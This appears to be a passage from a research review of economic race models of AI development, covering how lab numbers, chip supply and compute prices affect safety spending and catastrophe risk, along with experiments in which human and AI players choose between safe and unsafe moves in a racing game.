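*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that build products on one lab's AI. Accidents cost those companies money through damaged reputations and penalties, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The lab may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit. Since the model has only one lab, the pressure for safety comes from competition among that lab's customers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes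 that additional safety spending never makes the AI less useful.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two competing developers. Each can launch its AI at once or spend a period testing it first. Launching early wins a larger share of the market, but if the AI turns out to be unsafe, the developer withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. When private testing works well, the developers would earn more in total if both waited, yet each may launch early for fear of losing the market.

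Competition can also make developers wait too long to launch when private testing is poor and the two products are likely to share the same flaws. Each developer can then learn from the other's launch whether its own product is safe, so each has a reason to let the other go first. Choi and colleagues find that the outcome shifts from rushing to excessive waiting as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe.

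A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but withdrawal would not undo the disaster that Armstrong and colleagues have in mind. Market discipline seems likely to protect safety that customers can see, and a close rival might strengthen it because unhappy customers can switch. It gives companies much less reason to run expensive tests for rare dangers that would harm people who never bought the product. The original model still seems a reasonable guide for those tests.

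The assumption of a single winner affects the results more. At present several labs sell strong models at once, and being slightly behind does not put a lab out of business. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, analyses a contest in which every developer has a product. Each chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its AI, and looser restrictions make the product stronger. If the loosest AI crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. In any stable outcome, all the developers end up equally loose, because a developer stricter than the loosest weakens its own product without making the world safer. How cautious they can all be persuaded to be depends only on the developer that cares most about winning.

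Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case and that more developers reduce recklessness. In his equilibrium condition, the incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1) × π / (*N* × (*N* + π)),

where *N* is the number of developers and π (pi) is the gain from winning instead of losing, as a multiple of the harm from a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, the incentive is 0.100 with two developers, 0.095 with three and 0.073 with five, so extra rivals help, though the third barely does. If π is 2, it rises from 0.25 to 0.27 when a third developer joins. The two cases meet at a π of 1, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.5 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. Polborn's optimism about extra rivals therefore holds only if the keenest developer would suffer more from a catastrophe than it would gain by winning.

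Chips also have a different effect in Polborn's model. Helping team C has no effect on safety in the three-team example, but in Polborn's contest a new developer that cares more about winning than anyone else could make all the others less careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar danger when the loser's work can also cause a disaster. If both sides contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 1, the safety they choose in the no-information case is half what it would be if only the winner's work could cause a disaster. This is because caution slows only the side that takes it, and that side gets only part of the benefit.

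In some models, a narrower gap can instead increase safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind deploys a risky technology only if it catches up. Between highly hostile states, however, the shared risk can fall when the weaker one catches up. This exception probably matters more for the United States and China than for two American companies.

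Finally, the original model assigns each lab's capability at random, independently of its rivals', and a lab cannot buy more. Real labs buy capability, and copying brings them closer together than random draws would. Newer work drops this assumption. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, for example, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A lab can use an accelerator for either purpose, whereas in the original model, by Armstrong and colleagues, extra capability makes a lab more careful only if it lengthens the lead.

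## Compute in race models: added, divided or cheaper

In three newer race models, each lab can use compute for speed or safety, and each model fits a different effect of alternative supply.

A new lab's chips can come from a fixed total, which leaves other labs with less (divided compute), or from capacity the industry would not otherwise have had (added compute). Alternative chip supply could divide compute or add to it, because rival designs compete for the same memory and packaging today, but suppliers are also building new capacity. Competition among chip designers could also make compute cheaper for existing labs without adding a new lab.

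### Divided compute

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study the divided case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from May 2026. In their model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Spending on safety slows the firm down but makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins.

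In the model, the more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the more of the pool they spend on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm expects to lose from AGI rather than gain, but they all race anyway.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. According to an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on it alongside their work on capability, but make a catastrophe more likely when there are many.

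A simplified version, which is not the paper's own, shows how a critical number can arise. Suppose there are *n* equal labs, and each spends a share *s* of its chips on safety and the rest on speed. A lab's chance of reaching AGI in any month is proportional to its spending on speed, and its AGI is safe with probability *s*. A safe winner gains 1, the losers gain nothing, and a disaster costs every lab 1. Each lab has a 1/*n* chance of being the one that gets there, so the arrival of AGI is worth, on average,

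*s*/*n* − (1 − *s*)

to each of them. In equilibrium, every lab chooses

*s* = 0.75 + 0.25 × *w* × (*s*/*n* − (1 − *s*)),

where *w* is close to 0 when the labs have few chips and AGI is far off, and close to 1 when they have many chips and AGI is near. Everything after the plus sign is a quarter of what the race is worth to a lab. A lab that expects to do well out of the race has less reason to rush it, and a lab that expects to do badly has more.

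| Labs | Value of AGI's arrival to each lab, many chips | Risk of disaster, few chips | Risk of disaster, many chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | −0.14 | 25% | 29% |

In this model, extra chips lower the risk of disaster when two labs compete, leave it unchanged with three and raise it with five. The risk equals the share of chips used for speed, and splitting a large fixed pool among five labs instead of two raises the total used for speed by about 43%.

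With five labs, each lab loses 0.14 on average when AGI arrives, but a lab that dropped out would do worse. The other four would keep racing, and it would face the same 29% chance of disaster with no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in the Harris article, saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In the simplified version, the critical number of labs is 2 plus the prize for winning divided by the loss from a disaster. If the loss is ten times the prize, the critical number is 2.1, so extra chips would help a field of two labs and harm any larger one. If the prize is three times the loss, the critical number is 5. The paper's own formula may differ, but any version of this argument needs an estimate of how labs weigh winning against catastrophe, which is hard to get from outside the labs.

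Chips that go to a trailing lab instead of the leaders would make the race more dangerous if they make that lab a serious competitor. Conversely, xAI might have made the race slightly safer by renting a data centre to Anthropic, if xAI competes less hard as a result.

The paper suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. It also finds merit in a government-backed project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more careful. A government that controlled some of the chip supply could pursue either policy by deciding who gets the chips. Both policies are harder when labs can buy from several independent sellers.

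In Polborn's earlier contest, where extra developers can reduce recklessness, developers have no budget to divide between speed and safety. The model with a fixed pool fits chips better, because a chip used for a training run cannot do safety work at the same time. Polborn's contest may better fit release decisions, which use little compute.

### Added compute

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that every lab has its own chips, so a new lab takes none from the others. His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

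In this race model, each lab's compute doubles every six months. The lab puts 5% into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability grows twice as fast with four times as much research compute. The hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe would occur given that none has occurred yet, comes from having a powerful AI model and from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard from both. A year of safety research at the 5% level cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly therefore helps because labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, although they also spend longer at that level.

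Gan calls the hazard that one more month of delay removes the value of a month. It is large when labs are racing and small when they are already slow. A racing lab slows down until the value of a month has fallen to a hurdle,

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs. The hurdle has two parts.

- **Impatience, *Nr*.** The discount rate *r* is what a month's delay costs simply because the rewards come later. Gan sets it at 0.25% a month. If one company owned all the labs, the hurdle would be *r*. But each lab's own model accounts for only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a lab that delays by a month gets all the cost of waiting and only 1/*N* of the hazard reduction that a joint delay would bring. The month has to be *N* times as valuable before the lab will accept it. With three labs, this part is 0.75%.
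- **The contest, κ(*N* − 1)π.** One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves its odds. κ (kappa) measures how much: each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any rival by *e* to the power κ. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. *N* − 1 is the number of rivals from whom a lab can take the prize. π (pi) is the share of the industry's total stakes that the prize makes up. Gan makes the prize three times as valuable as each lab's other business, so with three labs π is 3/(3 + 3), or one half. This part is then 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

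Together they total about 8.3%. Three racing labs therefore refuse a month of delay unless it cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a company that owned all three would accept one that cut it by 0.0025.

The race requires both the contest between labs and each lab ignoring most of the hazard from its own research. Without the contest, labs would put only 0.33% of their compute into research. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, they would put in 3.1%. With both causes present, they would put in 50%, because ignoring most of the hazard also magnifies the gain from the contest.

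Adding a lab raises both parts of the hurdle. The table shows Gan's results, with the five-lab hurdle calculated from his formula.

| Labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

These percentages rest on scenario assumptions, so they are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend 50% on research. The three-lab row is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results. In another version, where three racing labs face a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give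 medians of 5% to 10% for related questions. The calibration fails below about 12%, where impatience and the shared hazard would push labs past 50% research even without a contest.

The order of the rows is more believable than the numbers in them. A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk. A fourth adds only six, because by then labs have no more compute to move into research, and a fifth adds nothing. If three labs are already close to the frontier, as they were on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, most of the risk that Gan's baseline attributes to extra labs is already present.

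The number of labs may also matter less than how decisive a head start is. If κ is halved, three labs spend 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe is 49%, lower than with two labs at the original κ. If κ is doubled, three labs behave like five. κ would be smaller if customers switched easily to later models, and larger if an early lead compounded.

A trailing lab has more influence here than team C had in the basic race model. If three labs are level and a fourth is a year behind, the fourth still has about a 12% chance of winning the prize at Gan's value of κ, compared with zero in the basic model. The leaders therefore have a little to gain by keeping ahead of it.

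### Where the added danger comes from

Gan's baseline assigns each lab 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a fourth lab makes the industry more dangerous only if it changes how fast labs go. He does this to isolate the effect on incentives. But a fourth lab training an equally powerful model is also a fourth place where something could go wrong. Gan therefore also considers a case where each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the total hazard in a three-lab industry.

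The hurdle in that case is

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

The impatience part no longer grows with *N*, because each lab's share of its own hazard stays the same. The contest part is largest with three labs and then falls. As labs are added, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so its other business makes up more of what it stands to lose in a catastrophe. With five labs the hurdle is 7.5%, the same as with two.

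Each lab can therefore become more careful while the industry becomes more dangerous. Interpolating between the values Gan reports gives roughly the following results.

| Labs | Compute spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 56% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 44% | 83% |
| 5 | 34% | 87% |

Each lab behaves the same whether there are two labs or five, but the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as high with five. Gan finds that total risk rises with each lab added from one to five, but describes this as a numerical result for his calibration, not a general theorem.

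This changes how useful evidence about new labs would be. Showing that labs did not cut safety work after a new competitor arrived would answer the worry about incentives but not the other one.

A different assumption makes extra followers nearly harmless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and assume that developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, and that the danger depends only on the leader's technology. Even a close follower then adds danger only if it makes the leader go further. This seems right for a danger that depends on crossing some unknown threshold for the first time, but wrong for the danger of a developer failing to secure its model, since a careless follower could make that mistake even if the leader had not.

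### More chips for the same labs

In Gan's equations, capability depends on the amount of research compute, while safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of compute that goes to safety, which he fixes. Suppose every lab's chips double. In a race between two or three labs, each would want the same amount of research compute as before, so it would halve its research share and use the extra chips to serve customers. The takeoff period and the risk would not change. In a race between four or five labs, each already puts as much compute as it can into research, so the labs would use the extra chips to go faster.

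By the same reasoning, the risk differs by only about two percentage points depending on whether a fourth lab adds chips or divides the existing supply. If it brings a full set, each lab spends 95% on research and the risk is 81%. If four labs share what three had, each has 75% as many chips, and 95% of that is about 71% of a full set. The risk is then roughly 79%, by interpolation. Most of the increase from the three-lab risk of 75% therefore comes from the extra competitor. With a fixed hazard per lab, the risk would be the same in both cases, since four labs would not want to use all their chips for research.

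This result depends on two of Gan's assumptions. The first is that labs earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose nothing by moving that compute to other uses. Real labs need the revenue. The second is that labs cannot choose how much to spend on safety. Gan notes that if they could, they would move customers' compute into safety, again at no loss. When he instead requires every lab to spend 25% on safety, three labs raise their research to 75% and the risk falls to 54%, with the faster research offsetting part of the safety gain.

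The assumption that safety knowledge does not grow with total compute matters most for chips. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, makes a similar assumption. In its model, safety improves at a constant rate whatever the firms do, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds safety. In a model like that, chips that let racing firms develop faster widen the gap. If more chips also speed up safety research, the gap might not widen.

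If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would advance the whole industry, so the hurdle in Gan's model would fall to *r* regardless of the number of labs. Real open releases come late and leave out a lot. They also reach foreign rivals, which Gan does not model.

### Cheaper compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let safety improve with compute and ask what happens when the price changes. Each lab buys as much compute as it likes and divides it between performance and safety:

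performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is. α (alpha) is how quickly safety improves with more compute, and β (beta) is how quickly performance does. θ (theta) is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If θ is 1, a system that performs twice as well is half as safe for the same safety compute. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. Safety is expressed as odds, so a lab with a safety of 9 has a nine-in-ten chance of not causing a disaster. In the main version of the model, any lab can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

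For two identical labs, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

Suppose both labs respond to cheaper compute by doubling the compute they put into each use. Safety then changes by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, as in the example Jensen and colleagues plot, safety falls when θ > 1. Suppose also that each lab starts with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, which gives an 81% chance that neither causes one.

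| θ | Change in safety odds | New odds for each lab | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.19 | 10.7 to 1 | 84% |
| 1 | none | 9 to 1 | 81% |
| 1.5 | × 0.84 | 7.6 to 1 | 78% |

Cheap chips help if safety is only moderately harder to achieve for better systems, because labs then gain enough extra safety to keep up with the extra performance. If safety gets much harder, performance grows faster than safety. Labs will also change how they split their compute, which this arithmetic leaves out, but Jensen and colleagues find that the threshold between the two cases stays the same.

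They cite work in which models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly with size, which is weak evidence that α and β are close. θ is harder to estimate, because refusing harmful requests in a chatbot is very different from keeping a system smarter than its developers under control, and θ could be small for one and large for the other.

In this model, the price of compute matters only relative to the prize. H100 rents rose in early 2026, which would count as more expensive compute if the expected reward for leading in AI had stayed the same. If the reward grew faster than the rents, compute became effectively cheaper. A second source of chips that only kept rents from rising further would therefore also count as making compute cheaper, even though no lab's bill went down.

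### Cheaper compute for one lab

Chip sellers can also charge labs different prices. Jensen and colleagues note that cloud companies regularly do this, and give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example.

Suppose two labs spend the same amount on performance, but the leader gets twice as much performance from the same compute. With β at 0.5 and equal chip prices, the leader wins 67% of the time. If the leader gets its chips at half price and spends the same amount, its performance rises by a factor of 1.41, which widens the gap, and it wins 74% of the time. If the follower gets the discount instead, the gap narrows and the leader wins 59% of the time.

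Whether a discount for the leader or the follower is better for safety depends on θ. When θ is high, labs in a close race cut corners, so helping the leader is better because it relieves the pressure on the lab most likely to win. When θ is very high, giving neither lab a discount is better still. When θ is low, both labs are willing to spend on safety, but a discount for the leader forces the follower to cut corners to stay in the race. Helping the follower is then better, at least if any lab can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the leader is better for almost any plausible θ (above −1).

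A small discount on one lab's chips can lower safety, but a big enough discount always raises it if the lab cares only about winning and its rivals can't buy chips elsewhere. When the lab's chips are nearly free and its rivals pay full price, the rivals can hardly compete, so the lab can spend heavily on safety. A lab that also wanted better AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance. A single dominant seller might be able to create such a lead on purpose. A wide choice of chips would take away that power, along with the seller's power to back the wrong lab.

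The results on cautious labs are the least intuitive. Jensen and colleagues define a cautious lab in two ways, as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve or as one that expects to lose more from a disaster.

Under the first definition, a discount for the cautious lab is better than one for its rival if the labs' beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, helping the cautious lab often makes things worse. If any lab can cause a disaster, a discount for the cautious lab is not reliably better than one for its rival.

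Under the second definition, it is often better to help the less cautious lab. If the cautious lab gets the discount, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious lab may be unable to make up the difference. If the less cautious lab gets it, that lab faces less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the cautious lab still gives up little of its own. So even a chip seller that identified the most responsible lab could not assume that selling it cheap chips would reduce the risk.

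Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model at many test values but did not prove them. Their model also leaves out labs entering or leaving the race, a big omission for the question of chip supply because it cannot show whether lower prices would bring in a new competitor. If cheap compute makes each of three labs a little safer but also brings in a fourth, Gan's results suggest that the added risk from the fourth could easily outweigh the improvement.

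### Predictions for each kind of supply

The table compares the predictions, using Gan's case of three labs as the starting point where a number is available.

| Supply scenario | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan | Jensen and colleagues | Where they disagree, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new lab takes chips from the others (divided) | Riskier | Riskier: 75% to about 79% | No entry in the model | They agree |
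| A new lab brings its own chips (added) | Riskier | Riskier: 75% to 81%, or about 83% with a fixed hazard per lab | No entry in the model | They agree on the risk. Each lab speeds up in Gan's baseline but slows down if hazard is fixed per lab |
| Every existing lab gets more or cheaper chips | Safer below the critical number of labs, riskier above it | No change with two or three labs, riskier with four or five | Safer if θ is below α/β, riskier if above | **Disagree.** Gan's labs cannot buy more safety with extra chips. The others can, but one result turns on the number of labs and the other on how safety scales |
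| Only the leader gets cheaper chips | Outside the main results | No change unless the leader is short of chips | Safer if the discount is huge; otherwise depends on θ | **Disagree.** Gan's leader has no use for more research compute than it has already chosen |
| Only the follower gets cheaper chips | Outside the main results | Riskier only if the follower lacked the chips to keep pace | Better than helping the leader if θ is low, worse if it is high | **Disagree**, for the same reason |
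| A more cautious lab gets the chips | A cautious public project can help | One slow lab helps much less than a rule for all | Often worse than helping its rival | **Disagree.** Rivals become more careful in the first model and may cut corners in the third |

Race models disagree most about the scenario closest to what alternative supply has done so far, which is to give existing labs more chips. The disagreement is about how labs use the extra chips. If labs use them for safety research as readily as for training, and that research gets results, more compute need not mean more danger. Outsiders cannot yet check this well because labs rarely publish how they divide their compute between the two.

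## How trailing labs behave when they can catch up

In Gan's model and the one by Jensen and colleagues, every lab stays in the race. Real labs can give up, and a lab that is far behind has good reason to. New chips might lead a trailing lab to spend more on racing or take bigger risks, or they might change nothing because the lab is still too far behind.

### Why distant followers ease off

Economists have studied this problem in patent races, in which several companies spend money on the same invention and only the first to finish gets the patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that a small lead can make a rival quit at once if the rival can see the lead and has no way of jumping ahead. In the model of Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, progress depends partly on luck, so the follower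 still has some chance of winning. Both companies try harder as the gap between them shrinks, and the leader tries harder than the follower. When a competitor tries less hard because its chances are poor, economists call this the discouragement effect.

A small example, not taken from either paper, shows the same pattern. Suppose two labs are competing for a prize worth 100, and the leader needs one more breakthrough to win it. The labs compete for each breakthrough by spending money, and each lab's chance of getting there first equals its share of their combined spending. The table shows how much each lab would spend on the next breakthrough.

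| Follower's position | Leader spends | Follower spends | Follower's chance of winning the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| One breakthrough behind | 14.1 | 4.7 | 12.5% |
| Two breakthroughs behind | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.6% |

When the labs are level, each spends 25 for an even chance at 100, so being level is worth 25. A follower one breakthrough behind can only draw level with its next success, so it is competing for 25. The leader is competing for 75, the difference between winning now and being caught, so the follower spends a third as much as the leader. A follower two breakthroughs behind has almost nothing to gain from its next success, and the leader can spend less.

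If new chips moved the follower from two breakthroughs behind the leader to one, total spending on the next breakthrough would rise from about 1.5 to about 19, with the leader spending three-quarters of it. If the chips brought the follower level with the leader, total spending would be 50. Chips that put a distant lab within reach of the lead could therefore restart the leader's effort as well as the lab's own, while chips for a lab that stayed far behind would change very little.

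These race models don't include safety. A leader that reduces its effort might spend the time on testing, or it might just save the money. More effort makes the race more dangerous only if it displaces precautions or brings dangerous capabilities before anyone can prepare for them.

The discouragement effect is probably weaker among AI labs than in a patent race. A lab in second or third place can still sell its models, and frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest that leapfrogging is common. Falling behind also seems to have made Meta spend more, at least on researchers. xAI's decision to rent a data centre to Anthropic looks more like discouragement, but xAI is also expanding its other main site. The effect is more plausible for a start-up or a national champion such as Mistral, which might not attempt a frontier model unless it could get a large amount of compute.

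### People in a two-company race

A discouraged competitor may put in less effort, but it may also take more risks because it has little to lose. In earlier contest experiments, people often took more risks when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took nearly everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this in a game about competing technology companies. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company and raced against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in the short run. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2.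 If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. A winner then risked a setback that wiped out all its earnings, but players who finished behind did not face this risk. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

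Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on, and the average earnings that two players could have expected if both had stuck to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Each earns if both always Safe | Each earns if both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
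| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, a pair would have done far better by playing Safe together, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but participants were not. The 10% group, added later, was somewhat less careful than the others. Participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles before the race, did not predict their choices in the race.

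The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a participant would choose Unsafe. In the study's fullest statistical model, a participant who had just played Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time had about a 65% chance of choosing it if the rival had just done so.

The evidence on being behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a one-step lead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. But when a player had just chosen Unsafe, the same model implies that a one-step lead went with a slightly higher chance, about 54% or 55%. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that could be chance.

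Some of this confusion comes from how players fall behind. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to be in front, while those behind have usually been playing Safe. The experiment did not assign anyone a starting lead, so it can't separate the effect of being behind from the traits of players who tend to fall behind. The findings about position and the rival's last move also came from analyses the researchers had not planned. In the planned type of analysis, both effects were in the same direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

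This experiment therefore provides more evidence that competitors match a rival's shortcuts than that they gamble when behind. If AI labs behave the same way, a careless follower would be dangerous even if it never took the lead, because its rivals might copy its shortcuts.

### AI models in the same race, with more companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on the same game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human participants' 56%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

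The models differed from people in more than their averages. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people's choices barely changed between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Pham and colleagues also sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two.

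The researchers then ran races among three, four and five copies of each of the two OpenAI models, 180 races in all. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices and what each company earns in a round when all make the same choice, calculated from the game's payoff rule.

| Companies | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Round earnings, all Safe | Round earnings, all Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
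| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5-nano was less careful with four companies than with three, but somewhat more careful again with five, and GPT-5.4-nano hardly changed. This is a little surprising, because extra rivals increase the reward for getting ahead. A player who breaks a tie gets all 100 units instead of an equal share, which is a gain of 50 units with two companies and 80 with five.

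The biggest difference is between these races and the two-company game, where GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe less often, about 55% of the time. The increase should not be attributed to the third company, because Pham and colleagues did not run a matched two-company version, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer. The other model barely changed, choosing Unsafe 14% of the time with two companies and 16% with three.

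The results on position were mixed too. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as liking big risks, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that choosing Unsafe often is what puts a model in the lead. For the models tested with a range of such descriptions, going from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any effect of position.

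It is also doubtful that the AI players fully understood the game. On a comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but they did not take this test. AI players are cheap enough to run thousands of races, which makes them useful for finding effects to test on people, but they are poor evidence of what a company's managers would do.

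### When carelessness spreads

Researchers have also studied how careless behaviour spreads by calculating which strategies would prevail among developers, rather than running experiments with human players. *To regulate or not* models a population of developers who race in pairs. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start carefully and then copy their rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to strategies that earned more.

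Suppose the prize is close enough to matter much more than profits along the way, and careless developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two developers split the prize whether both are careful or both are careless. The careless pair therefore does better per round if its chance of avoiding a setback is above 1/1.5, which means the risk of a setback is below one third.

Carelessness can spread even when the risk of a setback is much higher than 33%. If a developer is equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival, being careful wins it half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one, for an average of 0.25. Being careless wins it the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, for an average of 0.75. It also gets the prize 1.5 times as fast, which raises the value to 1.125 if it avoids a setback. Being careful is the better choice only if the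 chance of avoiding a setback is below 0.25/1.125, which means a risk above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the population drifts towards carelessness even though developers would all be better off careful.

With more developers in each race, one of them is more likely to be careless and win. The 33% threshold stays the same, but the upper threshold becomes

1 − 1 / (*s* × *N* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)),

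where *s* is the speed of a careless developer relative to a careful one and *N* is the number of developers. At a speed of 1.5, the threshold rises from 78% with two developers to 88% with three, 92% with four and 94% with five. New labs thus make it harder for precautions to survive without regulation, although most of the damage is already done with two.

If the prize is far off, ordinary profits matter more and precautions usually survive. In the paper's main example, the prize is worth 10,000 and each round's market is worth 4. Spread over 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 a round, far more than the market. Spread over a million rounds, it is worth only 0.01 a round. At a 60% risk of a setback, carelessness prevails in the short race and precautions prevail in the long one. More compute for the industry probably brings the prize closer, which would make AI development more like the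 short race even if no follower gained on the leader.

The thresholds in the short race stay the same even when a careless developer's setback also wipes out its careful rival's earnings, because the careful rival was going to lose the prize anyway. The model leaves out people outside the race, so the claim that carelessness is best below 33% is only about what is best for developers.

In the basic version of the model, all developers are equally strong. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) makes them unequal by having a few compete against many rivals while most compete against only a few. Developers with many rivals earn more because they run more races, so others copy them. In short races, this inequality makes carelessness less common, and forcing the developers with the most rivals to be careful reduces it further.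 In long races, one permanently careful developer in a thousand was usually enough to get the whole population to take precautions, provided it was the one with the most rivals.

This gives little comfort about frontier labs, because the handful that exist nearly all compete with one another, which is close to the equal case. The benefit also mostly disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of races. Being better connected is also different from having more chips, and in both papers' models, a developer can move faster than another only by cutting safety.

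Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model of their own experiment, adding a strategy that starts Unsafe and then copies the rival. If developers reliably copy success, the model predicts about 99% Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Participants actually chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The model came closer when the researchers assumed that people copy success only weakly and often switch strategy at random, so some of the improved fit probably comes from noise. The 90% prediction also depends on the game's odd rule that only winners risk a setback. A player who starts Safe and then matches an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and is never in danger, whereas a lab that stayed behind would still be exposed to a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

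### Catching up with chips instead of risks

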